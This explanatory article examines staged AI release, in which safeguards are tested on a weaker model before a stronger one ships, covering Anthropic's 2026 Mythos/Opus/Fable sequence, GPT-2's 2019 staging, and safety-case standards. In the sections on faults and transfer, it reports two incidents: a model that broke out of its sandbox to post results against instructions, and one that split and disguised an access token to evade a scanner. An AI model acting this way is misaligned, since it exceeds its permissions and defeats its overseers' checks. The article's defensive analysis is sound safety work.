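# Testing safeguards on a weaker AI model before releasing a stronger one

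## What the practice is and how it began

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold a powerful model back from the public, test its safeguards on a weaker public model, and release the powerful one once they judge the safeguards ready. They do this because they worry about misuse, since a model that can repair a hospital's software can also help someone break into it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, laid out the clearest plan of this kind in April 2026 and made a stronger model generally available nine weeks later.

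The model it held back was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview's lead over the public models varied by test. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known flaws from a description, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports a score of 83%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. The gap was much wider in writing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in). Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded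 reliably in a later, formal version of the exercise that left out some of the browser's defences.

Anthropic therefore gave the model only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. For everyone else, Anthropic planned to launch new cyber safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, from the tier below Mythos, and to refine them on "a model that does not pose the same level of risk". It eventually aimed to release "Mythos-class" models broadly, meaning that tier in general, but did not promise to release Mythos Preview itself. Its announcement gave no date and no score that the safeguards had to reach.

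Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, noting that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which protections a model needs, did not require it to do so. It is unclear how much of a reversal this was. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned a general release of this version, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. He also expected other companies to release models with similar powers within six to 18 months, so the arrangement would be useful only for a limited time.

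| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | The stronger model, held back |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | General public | First weaker model with the new cyber safeguards |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | General public | Stronger safeguards for Mythos-class models still in development |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General public | First Mythos-class model on general release |

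Opus 4.7 was weaker partly by design. During training, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its cyber abilities in particular, and it released the model with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk hacking. When Opus 4.8 followed, Anthropic still believed Mythos-class models needed stronger cyber safeguards, but expected to release those models to all customers "in the coming weeks". Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported the same forecast on 28 May, and the release came twelve days later.

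### The basic terms

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. The same ability can also have good uses, just as a locksmith's skill can let you back into your own house or let a burglar in. A *safeguard* is any measure that keeps a dangerous capability from being used. AI developers combine several safeguards, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, checking accounts and monitoring traffic.

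A *classifier* does much of the safeguarding. It is a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Email spam filters are a familiar example. A *probe* is a small detector that does a similar job, but it reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) instead of its text.

Both can err in two directions. A *false positive* is a harmless request that a classifier blocks, like a job offer that lands in the spam folder. The opposite error is a harmful request that gets through, either by chance or because someone used a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked.

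*Restricted access* means releasing a model only to vetted organisations or people. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools already available. A navigation app, for example, gives a tourist a lot of uplift but an experienced taxi driver very little. Because uplift is measured against existing tools, a model that only repeats information found in any library adds little danger, even if the topic is alarming.

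### Three practices under one name

Developers and commentators use the phrase "staged release" for at least three practices, which differ in whether the model, the group of users, or the available functions change from one stage to the next.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public so that it could watch its new safeguards under real use, including odd and malicious requests, before putting a Mythos-class model behind similar safeguards. Releasing a weaker model first gives the developer evidence from the general public, but about a different model from the one it is worried about.

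Releasing the same model to a few people first changes the users. Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing is an example, and Axios reported, from an unnamed source, that OpenAI was preparing a similar limited release through a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber. Here the evidence concerns the right model but comes from the wrong people, at least if the question is whether safeguards hold against attackers. Vetted defenders have little reason to attack them, and Anthropic in any case did not block these partners. According to the *System Card*, probes watched their use for three categories:

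- prohibited uses, which almost never have an innocent purpose, such as developing a computer worm
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, where some purposes are innocent but an attacker could do significant damage
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for flaws, which are frequently benign

Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses of generally released models with strong cyber abilities, and in many or most cases high-risk dual uses too. It could therefore learn from Glasswing how often the probes fired on legitimate security work, but not how a blocked attacker would respond.

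Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers may use, but with some functions blocked. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to the less capable Opus 4.8, an arrangement known as a *fallback*. The underlying model keeps its full capability, so a successful jailbreak would give a user access to it.

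Real releases mix these practices. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has run three tiers of access for security professionals, which offer its most capable models with reduced blocking to those who qualify. The tiers vary both who can use the models and which functions are available. Anthropic's sequence from April to June drew on all three practices, so a good result in June is hard to credit to any one of them.

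### GPT-2 in four sizes, 2019

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, ran the first prominent trial of releasing a weaker model before a stronger one. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting the next word. It withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications" and published a much smaller one instead. MIT Technology Review found that some researchers thought this a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" that May.

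OpenAI released the model in stages by size, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It waited between releases so that it could study the risks and use findings from the smaller models to make decisions about the larger ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI also practised restricted access by letting four research institutions study the models, including sizes it had not yet released.

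OpenAI considered three findings before it released the full version of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for this and no actual misuse. However, a partner institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideologies.

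The research on detection bears most directly on later practice. OpenAI wanted to know whether software could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, where guessing would give 50%. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest, which OpenAI still considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. In August, it had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. Solaiman and colleagues also found that detectors trained on a larger model's text worked well on a smaller model's, but those trained on a smaller model's text did worse on a larger one's. The parallel with the classifiers of 2026 is loose, because these detectors sorted finished text and did not block requests. Still, safeguards fitted to a weaker model could lose accuracy on a stronger one in the same way.

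OpenAI concluded that the process had worked well enough to recommend, and offered it as a test case for developers of more powerful models. It is harder to tell how much the staging itself achieved. OpenAI monitored public forums, but acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would not show up there. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI finished the schedule partly to provide one complete example to learn from. Little observed misuse of the small models is also weak evidence about better ones, since OpenAI itself thought that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent.

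GPT-2's release also differed from what happened in 2026 because OpenAI published the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that lets anyone run the model on their own machine. OpenAI therefore had no way to place a classifier between the user and the model. The stages tested how the world would react to GPT-2 and gave people time to adapt, but they did not test safeguards on the model. The danger was also far vaguer than in 2026. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's general precaution about a model that proved harmless with the specific prospect of giving attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

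### Protections ahead of proven need, 2025

Anthropic came closer to its later plan in May 2025, this time over weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections, grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), for models with more dangerous capabilities. A model needs the ASL-3 protections once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's most recent model that spring, fell well short of that threshold. But it had improved on some of the test tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 protections to its next, most advanced model whether or not the company had established by then that the model needed them.

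Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company activated the protections early because it wanted to be ready before they became mandatory and expected to have to correct them in use. Anthropic announced the model they covered, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold for requiring the protections. Such assessments take longer as models get closer to the threshold, and the company chose not to wait for the answer. It kept open the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Anthropic decided that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 could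 be released under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

The new protections were narrow classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time, at first only for biological weapons. Their main target was the *universal jailbreak*, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours rather than a single task. Anthropic worried about long projects in which a person repeatedly returns to the model for help. It did not aim to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin, which is easy to find elsewhere and so gives almost no uplift. Vetted users with a legitimate need could be exempted from some of the blocking and monitored instead.

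Before the launch, Anthropic also worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, to test these classifiers on the weaker model. It offered rewards to researchers who could find universal jailbreaks while the ASL-3 classifiers were guarding Sonnet 3.7, then moved the programme to Opus 4. So by 2025 Anthropic had already tested a safeguard on one model before using it on a stronger one, although only with researchers looking for faults on its behalf. The trial with Opus 4.7, eleven months later, included the general public.

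## The argument for testing on a weaker model first, and where it can fail

A public trial on Opus 4.7 helps Anthropic release a Mythos-class model safely only if several things are true at once:

1. Some faults in safeguards show only in real use.
2. A fault does less harm when the guarded model is weaker.
3. What the developer learns on the weaker model still holds for the stronger one.
4. The stronger model can wait.

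Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also suggests releasing a weaker version first, and counts a version with fewer tools as weaker. All four premises are plausible, but the hardest one for a developer to check in advance is that lessons from the weaker model carry over to the stronger one.

### Faults that show only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed. They occurred while OpenAI was internally trying out a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it ran in) and posted the results on GitHub. After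 this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before it let staff use the model again.

Anthropic had a similar experience with early versions of Mythos Preview. It admits in the system card that it did not know how risky those versions were when it first used them internally, because its automated audits do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. In both cases the model's own conduct caused the trouble, not a user's misuse, so they provide only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse.

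Hired testers also find serious faults before launch, so the premise that only use reveals them is too strong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after testing turned up two families of attack. But those testers were working towards eight set questions about weapons, and the public makes requests that nobody thought to put on a list. A company also needs millions of ordinary users to count false positives, and it can't hire enough people to imitate them. The weaker premise that use reveals some faults that tests miss still holds.

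The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, rejects learning by deployment altogether. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. This objection is strong where the first failure could kill everyone. It is weaker against a trial on a model whose failures people can survive, which is the reason for choosing a weaker model. Still, developers must at some point release the stronger model for the first time, and the trial makes that release safer only to the extent that its lessons apply to the stronger model.

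### Less harm from the same fault

A jailbreak can't give a user more than the model itself is capable of. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes this point about gradual release, where a vulnerability found along the way may do less harm than the same vulnerability in a more capable version.

A weaker model can still be dangerous. Opus 4.6 could already reproduce two thirds of the known flaws in CyberGym. The premise also depends on the developer being able to repair or withdraw what it has released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights,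 as it had with GPT-2. Anthropic hosts its Claude models itself, so it can change their classifiers after release.

A public trial can also help attackers. Each blocked request gives a persistent attacker a clue about what the classifier blocks, and the clue stays useful if the same classifier later guards a stronger model. One reply is that attackers would have collected these clues anyway, and it is better that they do so on the weaker model, where a successful attack gains them less. This argument holds if the developer learns from the attempts at least as fast as the attackers do.

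### Lessons that carry over

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that this premise depends on how AI progresses. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from today's system how to make the next one safe. If a single model might leap to human-like intelligence, they can learn less from its predecessors. OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to this second view, which it held at the time. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagreed, according to Fortune (2025). He thought GPT-2's release already fitted the continuous view, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage's account is more convincing, given how OpenAI ran the four stages of the release in 2019.

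Lessons from testing safeguards on one model apply to the next only if the two models are similar enough. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The stronger model may not resemble the weaker one closely enough. Developers look for precursor abilities, which should appear before dangerous ones and give warning. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that the gap may be smaller than expected, so dangerous abilities could appear before the next scheduled test. *Declare and Justify* (2024) adds that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which would leave little time to build a track record.

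Both papers are about forecasting, but Anthropic did not have to forecast, because it had already built and measured Mythos Preview when it released Opus 4.7. It faced a narrower question, which was whether safeguards that worked on one model would work on another whose abilities it had measured. The size of the jump in ability between the models still matters. According to the system card, Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No public trial on an earlier model could have included a user who got that far with the model's help.

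### The price of waiting

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when it is worth delaying an AI model's release. A laboratory decides how long to keep a new AI model from attackers while defenders use it. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch a few software flaws in weekly rounds. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which takes about nine weeks to reach all users. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability κ that depends on the AI model in use, so a step takes 1/κ weeks on average.

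For Mythos Preview, the weekly probabilities are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. If both sides have the model, an attacker working on a single flaw needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, while the defender needs about 10, including a week to ship the patch. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6, with probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14, needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview finishes first.

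In the analysis with two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders exclusive access to the AI model for 24 weeks. This cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 because defenders made use of the delay. Withholding the AI model from everyone had no such advantage, since both attackers and defenders stayed at the old level.

The 24-week figure deserves little trust. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results. They also chose the penalty for delay from the range in which neither immediate release nor the longest possible wait is automatically best. Assuming one flaw instead of two halves the best window to 12 weeks. Their analysis also includes no safeguards, so attackers get full access when the window closes. It supports giving defenders a head start, but it has no bearing on whether a trial with a weaker model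 teaches the developer anything.

Defenders used their head start. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. In the mathematical model, writing and testing patches limits defenders more than finding flaws does. Anthropic seems to have met the same bottleneck, because in its Project Glasswing update it planned to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

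Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* objects that restricting release "only buys time", which fits Logan Graham's forecast that other companies would have similar models within 18 months. Schools and hospitals outside the programme may also be unable to use that time. Anthropic likewise said in its April announcement that defence work might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months. The developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, still thought giving them extra time was "a reasonable trade-off". This seems right as long as the patches arrive before a rival model does. Axios pointed out how short the wait turned out to be.

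### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the premises interact. Suppose a safeguard failure does 1 unit of harm on the weak model and 20 on the strong one. Untested safeguards fail with probability 0.3. If every lesson from the weak model transfers, the probability of failure on the strong model falls to 0.1.

Direct release of the strong model then has an expected harm of 20 × 0.3 = 6.0. Staged release has an expected harm of

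0.3 + 20 × (0.3 − 0.2t),

where t is the share of lessons that transfer. The first 0.3 is the expected harm from the weak model.

| Share of lessons that transfer (t) | Chance of failure on the strong model | Expected harm of staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 0.075 | 0.285 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 6.3 |

Staging breaks even at t = 0.075, so very little has to transfer for staging to be worthwhile. If the developer would have released the weak model anyway, the trial does not add the 0.3.

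This advantage is less secure than it looks, because a lesson carries over only if the fault appears on the weak model, the developer notices it, and the repair works on the strong one. If the chances of these are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, then t, the chance that all three happen, is about 0.25, and the advantage over direct release shrinks from 3.7 to 0.7.

False confidence can eliminate the remaining advantage of staging. For example, if the developer skips some red-teaming after an uneventful trial, and this raises the strong model's chance of failure by 0.035, expected harm rises by 20 × 0.035 = 0.7, enough to cancel that advantage. An expert quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of specialists, warned that staged deployment could give false assurance if the stages miss major risks.

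Testing on a model closer to the strong one gives more information about how the safeguards will work on the strong one, but it risks more harm. If a failure on the weak model did harm of 10 instead of 1, the trial's expected harm would be 3.0, and t would have to reach 0.75 before staging was worthwhile. Anthropic deliberately reduced Opus 4.7's cyber skills, which made a failure less harmful but widened the gap between the test model and the stronger one.

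Delay can make staged release better or worse. At t = 0.25, staged release is worse than immediate release if users forgo benefits worth more than 0.7 while they wait. But if defenders patch enough software in the meantime to cut the harm of a failure on the strong model from 20 to 15, the expected harm of staged release falls to 4.05 at t = 0.25, and to 4.8 even if nothing transfers. Most of that improvement comes from the patching, since waiting just as long without a trial would result in an expected harm of 15 × 0.3 = 4.5.

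### What should transfer

The mix of ordinary requests depends mostly on the users. Students will ask how a famous virus worked, and programmers will paste in code with security holes, whichever model answers them. A developer can therefore use the weaker model to learn how often a classifier produces false positives and where to set its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. These estimates will shift somewhat with the stronger model, because a better model attracts more difficult work, including more professional security work that resembles what the classifier is meant to block.

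Developers can also reuse one model's rules about what to block on another. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, allows some searching for vulnerabilities, as the weaker Opus 5 does, but otherwise blocks the same risky exchanges as Fable 5.

Account abuse should also be similar on the stronger model, because people who open accounts under false names or resell access exploit the sign-up process, which need not change with the model. Procedures for handling appeals, responding to alerts and checking who deserves an exemption need not change either. Alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program, which exempts security professionals from some blocking. By October 2026 the expanded programme covered both Opus 5.5 and the stronger Mythos 5.1.

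A text classifier may also stay about as strong when the model it guards changes. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifier systems, one guarding Claude Opus 4 and the other the older Sonnet 3.7. They thought the mismatch had little effect on the comparison, because earlier research had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on the robustness of its classifier. If so, a developer can swap the guarded model and most of what the developer has learned will still apply. But Cunningham and colleagues assumed this without testing it, and their two models were much closer in hacking ability than Opus 4.7 and a Mythos-class model are.

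### What may not transfer

Attackers have less reason to try hard on the weaker model. Some experts in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* noted that bad actors could wait for full deployment. A criminal with a working jailbreak might avoid using it on Opus 4.7, where Anthropic could notice and fix the vulnerability. A trial that turns up few jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards work. Waiting is risky for the criminal, though, because someone else may reveal the same jailbreak first, and a bug bounty gives people a reason to do so.

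The weaker model may also be unable to produce the answers that safeguards most need to block. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model below Opus, apparently recognised the same two promising bugs as Mythos Preview but could not turn them into a working attack. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one bug, and not reliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. Testing an output filter on the weaker models would therefore cover many plans and failed attempts but hardly any finished exploits. The developer can reduce this gap by having the stronger model write dangerous examples in private and training the filter on them, but the developer then has to guess what real attackers will ask for.

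Long tasks raise a related problem, because each step may look harmless even when the whole does not. In another OpenAI incident, a scanner blocked a long-running model from using an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token. A human attacker could divide a hacking job in the same way. Developers have few chances to observe this in a weaker model, because it tends to lose track of the task or give up. OpenAI's earlier models, for example, had stopped when they could not get their benchmark results out of the sandbox. OpenAI responded to the long-running model's behavior with a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. A developer can build such a monitor on a weaker model, but needs sessions of realistic length to find out what the monitor misses.

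Probes depend on the guarded model in a more literal way. In its simplest form, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Another model has different activations, and perhaps a different number of them, so the old w is useless. The developer can reuse the method and the labelled examples, but it has to train a new probe and test it again.

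Finally, a small classifier may have to judge work that it cannot follow. Cunningham and colleagues protected Opus 4 with classifiers built on Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line of models, so a classifier can be less capable than the model it monitors. You can recognise a recipe for a bomb without being able to write one. But their red-teaming covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not exploits too intricate for the classifier to understand. The GPT-2 detectors did worse on text from a larger model, which is weak evidence that small classifiers could struggle with a stronger model's work. It helps to have the classifier read the request together with the answer, since the request often reveals the purpose of work that is hard to follow. A larger classifier would also help, but it would make every exchange more expensive.

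### Other ways to test

A developer worried that results from the weaker model won't transfer to the stronger one could test the safeguards on the stronger model from the start. It could do this in several ways without a general release.

| Test | Guarded model | Who uses it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trial | Weaker | Anyone | Harms that only the stronger model makes possible |
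| Private red-teaming | Stronger | Hired or invited testers | Ordinary use and unforeseen requests |
| Classifier without blocking | Stronger | Staff or vetted users | How attackers respond to a block |
| Restricted access alone | Stronger | Vetted users | Whether safeguards would stop the public |

Private red-teaming is the most direct substitute, because testers try to break the real classifier while it is running on the real model. It is limited by the number of testers, the time they have and the attacks they can think of. Even measurements of what the model can do may be too low. Mythos Preview was still improving when outside testers reached their limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic treats their results as a lower bound.

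An easy way to count false positives is to run a classifier on real traffic without letting it block anything, which Cunningham and colleagues call shadow deployment. Anthropic's probes on Mythos Preview worked in a similar way among the Glasswing partners. This method does not suit a public release of a dangerous model, because harmful answers would reach users even if the classifier flagged them. A developer can instead replay old sessions in private. OpenAI did this with its long-running model, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. Replays are imperfect because the model may act differently the second time.

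Restricted access protects the public while it lasts, but people can get around it. According to Just Security, at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. In an older and worse case, described in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered the model as a hosted service.

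Unlike these alternatives, the public trial tests a working block on people the developer did not choose. It is probably worth running despite the weaker model's failures. But it cannot replace red-teaming on the stronger model, where testers can reach finished exploits and long tasks that the weaker model never gets to.

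## What developers and government testers ask for before release

Written standards rarely specify a result that safeguards must achieve before a developer releases a model. Developers mostly promise to argue convincingly that their safeguards are good enough, and then judge that argument themselves. The European Union (EU) has the most exact rule on using evidence about one model for another, and it lets developers do this when the second model is no more capable than the first. In 2026, Anthropic did the reverse, using evidence about a weaker model for a stronger one.

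### Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers four dangers: the production of known chemical or biological weapons, that of novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research, especially AI research. For each, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

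For known weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. The developer would probably have to show that attackers can't reliably and sustainably bypass the safeguards with jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works once and then stops would not necessarily invalidate the argument. For novel weapons, the safeguards have to hold against much stronger attackers, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

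Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. For known weapons, it promises to keep the ASL-3 protections it activated in 2025, or better ones, with classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. This minimum stays the same as models get stronger, even though the same jailbreak can do more harm on a stronger model. The industry recommendation for novel weapons would account for this by requiring more robustness, but at that threshold Anthropic plans only to extend protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of request.

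The four dangers do not include hacking by users. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking skills and no standard for the safeguards against them, so it did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview, though Anthropic did so because of the model's hacking skills. The safeguards on Opus 4.7 therefore had no written test to pass before Anthropic put similar ones on Fable 5. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats "even now". He understands the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk in practice.

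Anthropic's policy allows it to analyse "similar models" together if it justifies the grouping, but does not define "similar". Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is the closest the policy comes to limiting how far evidence from one model can be applied to another, since an analysis of Opus 4.7 could not serve as the analysis of a much stronger model. But Anthropic decides which differences are significant, and the new analysis may still draw on what the company learned about its safeguards from the older model.

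Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company must get an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, requests one, or if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

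OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its second version of April 2025, sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each of three areas: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

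OpenAI may use expert red-teaming, public bounties and the frequency of jailbreaks in past deployments to show that malicious users can't get what they want from a model. A public trial on a weaker model would provide evidence of jailbreak frequency, but OpenAI has no rule for discounting that evidence when the next model is more capable.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Once a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release. The safety case has to address the levels that model has reached, so a good record on a model that never reached them can support only part of it.

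### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers made such arguments for nuclear plants and railways long before AI developers did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described how a developer can make the case that its safeguards are sufficient in *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). The developer first states what the safeguards have to prevent and which attackers they have to stop. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. Setting the requirements first makes it harder for the developer to adjust them to fit a disappointing test result.

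*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. The developer first identifies a specific kind of harm and the people who might attempt it. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to help with that harm while the safeguards are running, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. An estimate of effort is more informative than a pass or fail result because a determined tester can eventually get past almost any safeguard.

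The developer puts the effort estimate into a model of uplift, which estimates how much extra harm the assistant causes with its safeguards in place. Some attackers will give up if getting past the safeguards takes too long, and others will go back to the tools they already had. After release, the developer keeps updating the estimate of harm. If someone publishes an easy jailbreak, attackers need less effort, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to respond before it rises too far.

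A much simpler calculation than theirs, with invented numbers, shows which parts of this argument could carry over to a stronger model. The number of extra successful attacks in a year is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × s,

where N is the number of people who try, p₀ is their chance of success with existing tools, p₁ is their chance with the model's full help, and s is the share who get past the safeguards. Suppose that 200 people try each year and that existing tools give each of them a 1% chance.

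| Guarded model | Chance of success with its help (p₁) | Share who get past the safeguards (s) | Extra successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Stronger, same share get through | 21% | 10% | 4 |
| Stronger, attackers persist longer | 21% | 30% | 12 |
| Stronger, with better safeguards | 21% | 2% | 0.8 |

Even if the same classifier took as many hours to defeat on both models, the risk would be five times as high on the stronger one, because each success gains the attacker more. To offset that increase, the developer would have to cut the share of attackers who get through from 10% to 2%. The risk could be 15 times as high if the greater reward also persuaded more people to keep trying. So the measurement of effort may transfer, but the developer has to estimate uplift again for the stronger model.

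Monitoring has to improve as well. If a universal jailbreak becomes public and everyone can get past the safeguards, the weaker model adds attacks at a rate of 8 a year and the stronger one at a rate of 40. Each week without a repair adds about 0.15 attacks with the weaker model and 0.77 with the stronger one, and 0.77 is nearly as many as the weaker model adds in a normal year. This probably overstates the danger for projects that take months, since a week of access might not get an attacker very far.

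The hardest inputs to find are how many people would try to get past the safeguards and when they would give up. Red-teamers can measure the hours a jailbreak takes, but they are paid to continue, so their persistence is weak evidence of how long a criminal would keep trying. A public trial could help if the developer can see when blocked users give up, though they may give up sooner on a weaker model.

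### Anthropic's own argument, and the filters that did not run

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains most parts of such a safety case for known chemical and biological weapons. It starts from the threat that individuals or small groups with limited resources could use a model to gain access to these weapons. Anthropic cites its ASL-3 measures as protection and says it also searches for widely available universal jailbreaks and fixes the ones it finds. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

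The main difference is that Anthropic's argument ends with a verbal rating, while the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper gets an estimate that changes with the effort needed for a jailbreak. A verbal rating makes it hard for readers to tell how much weaker the classifiers would have to be before Anthropic chose a different rating.

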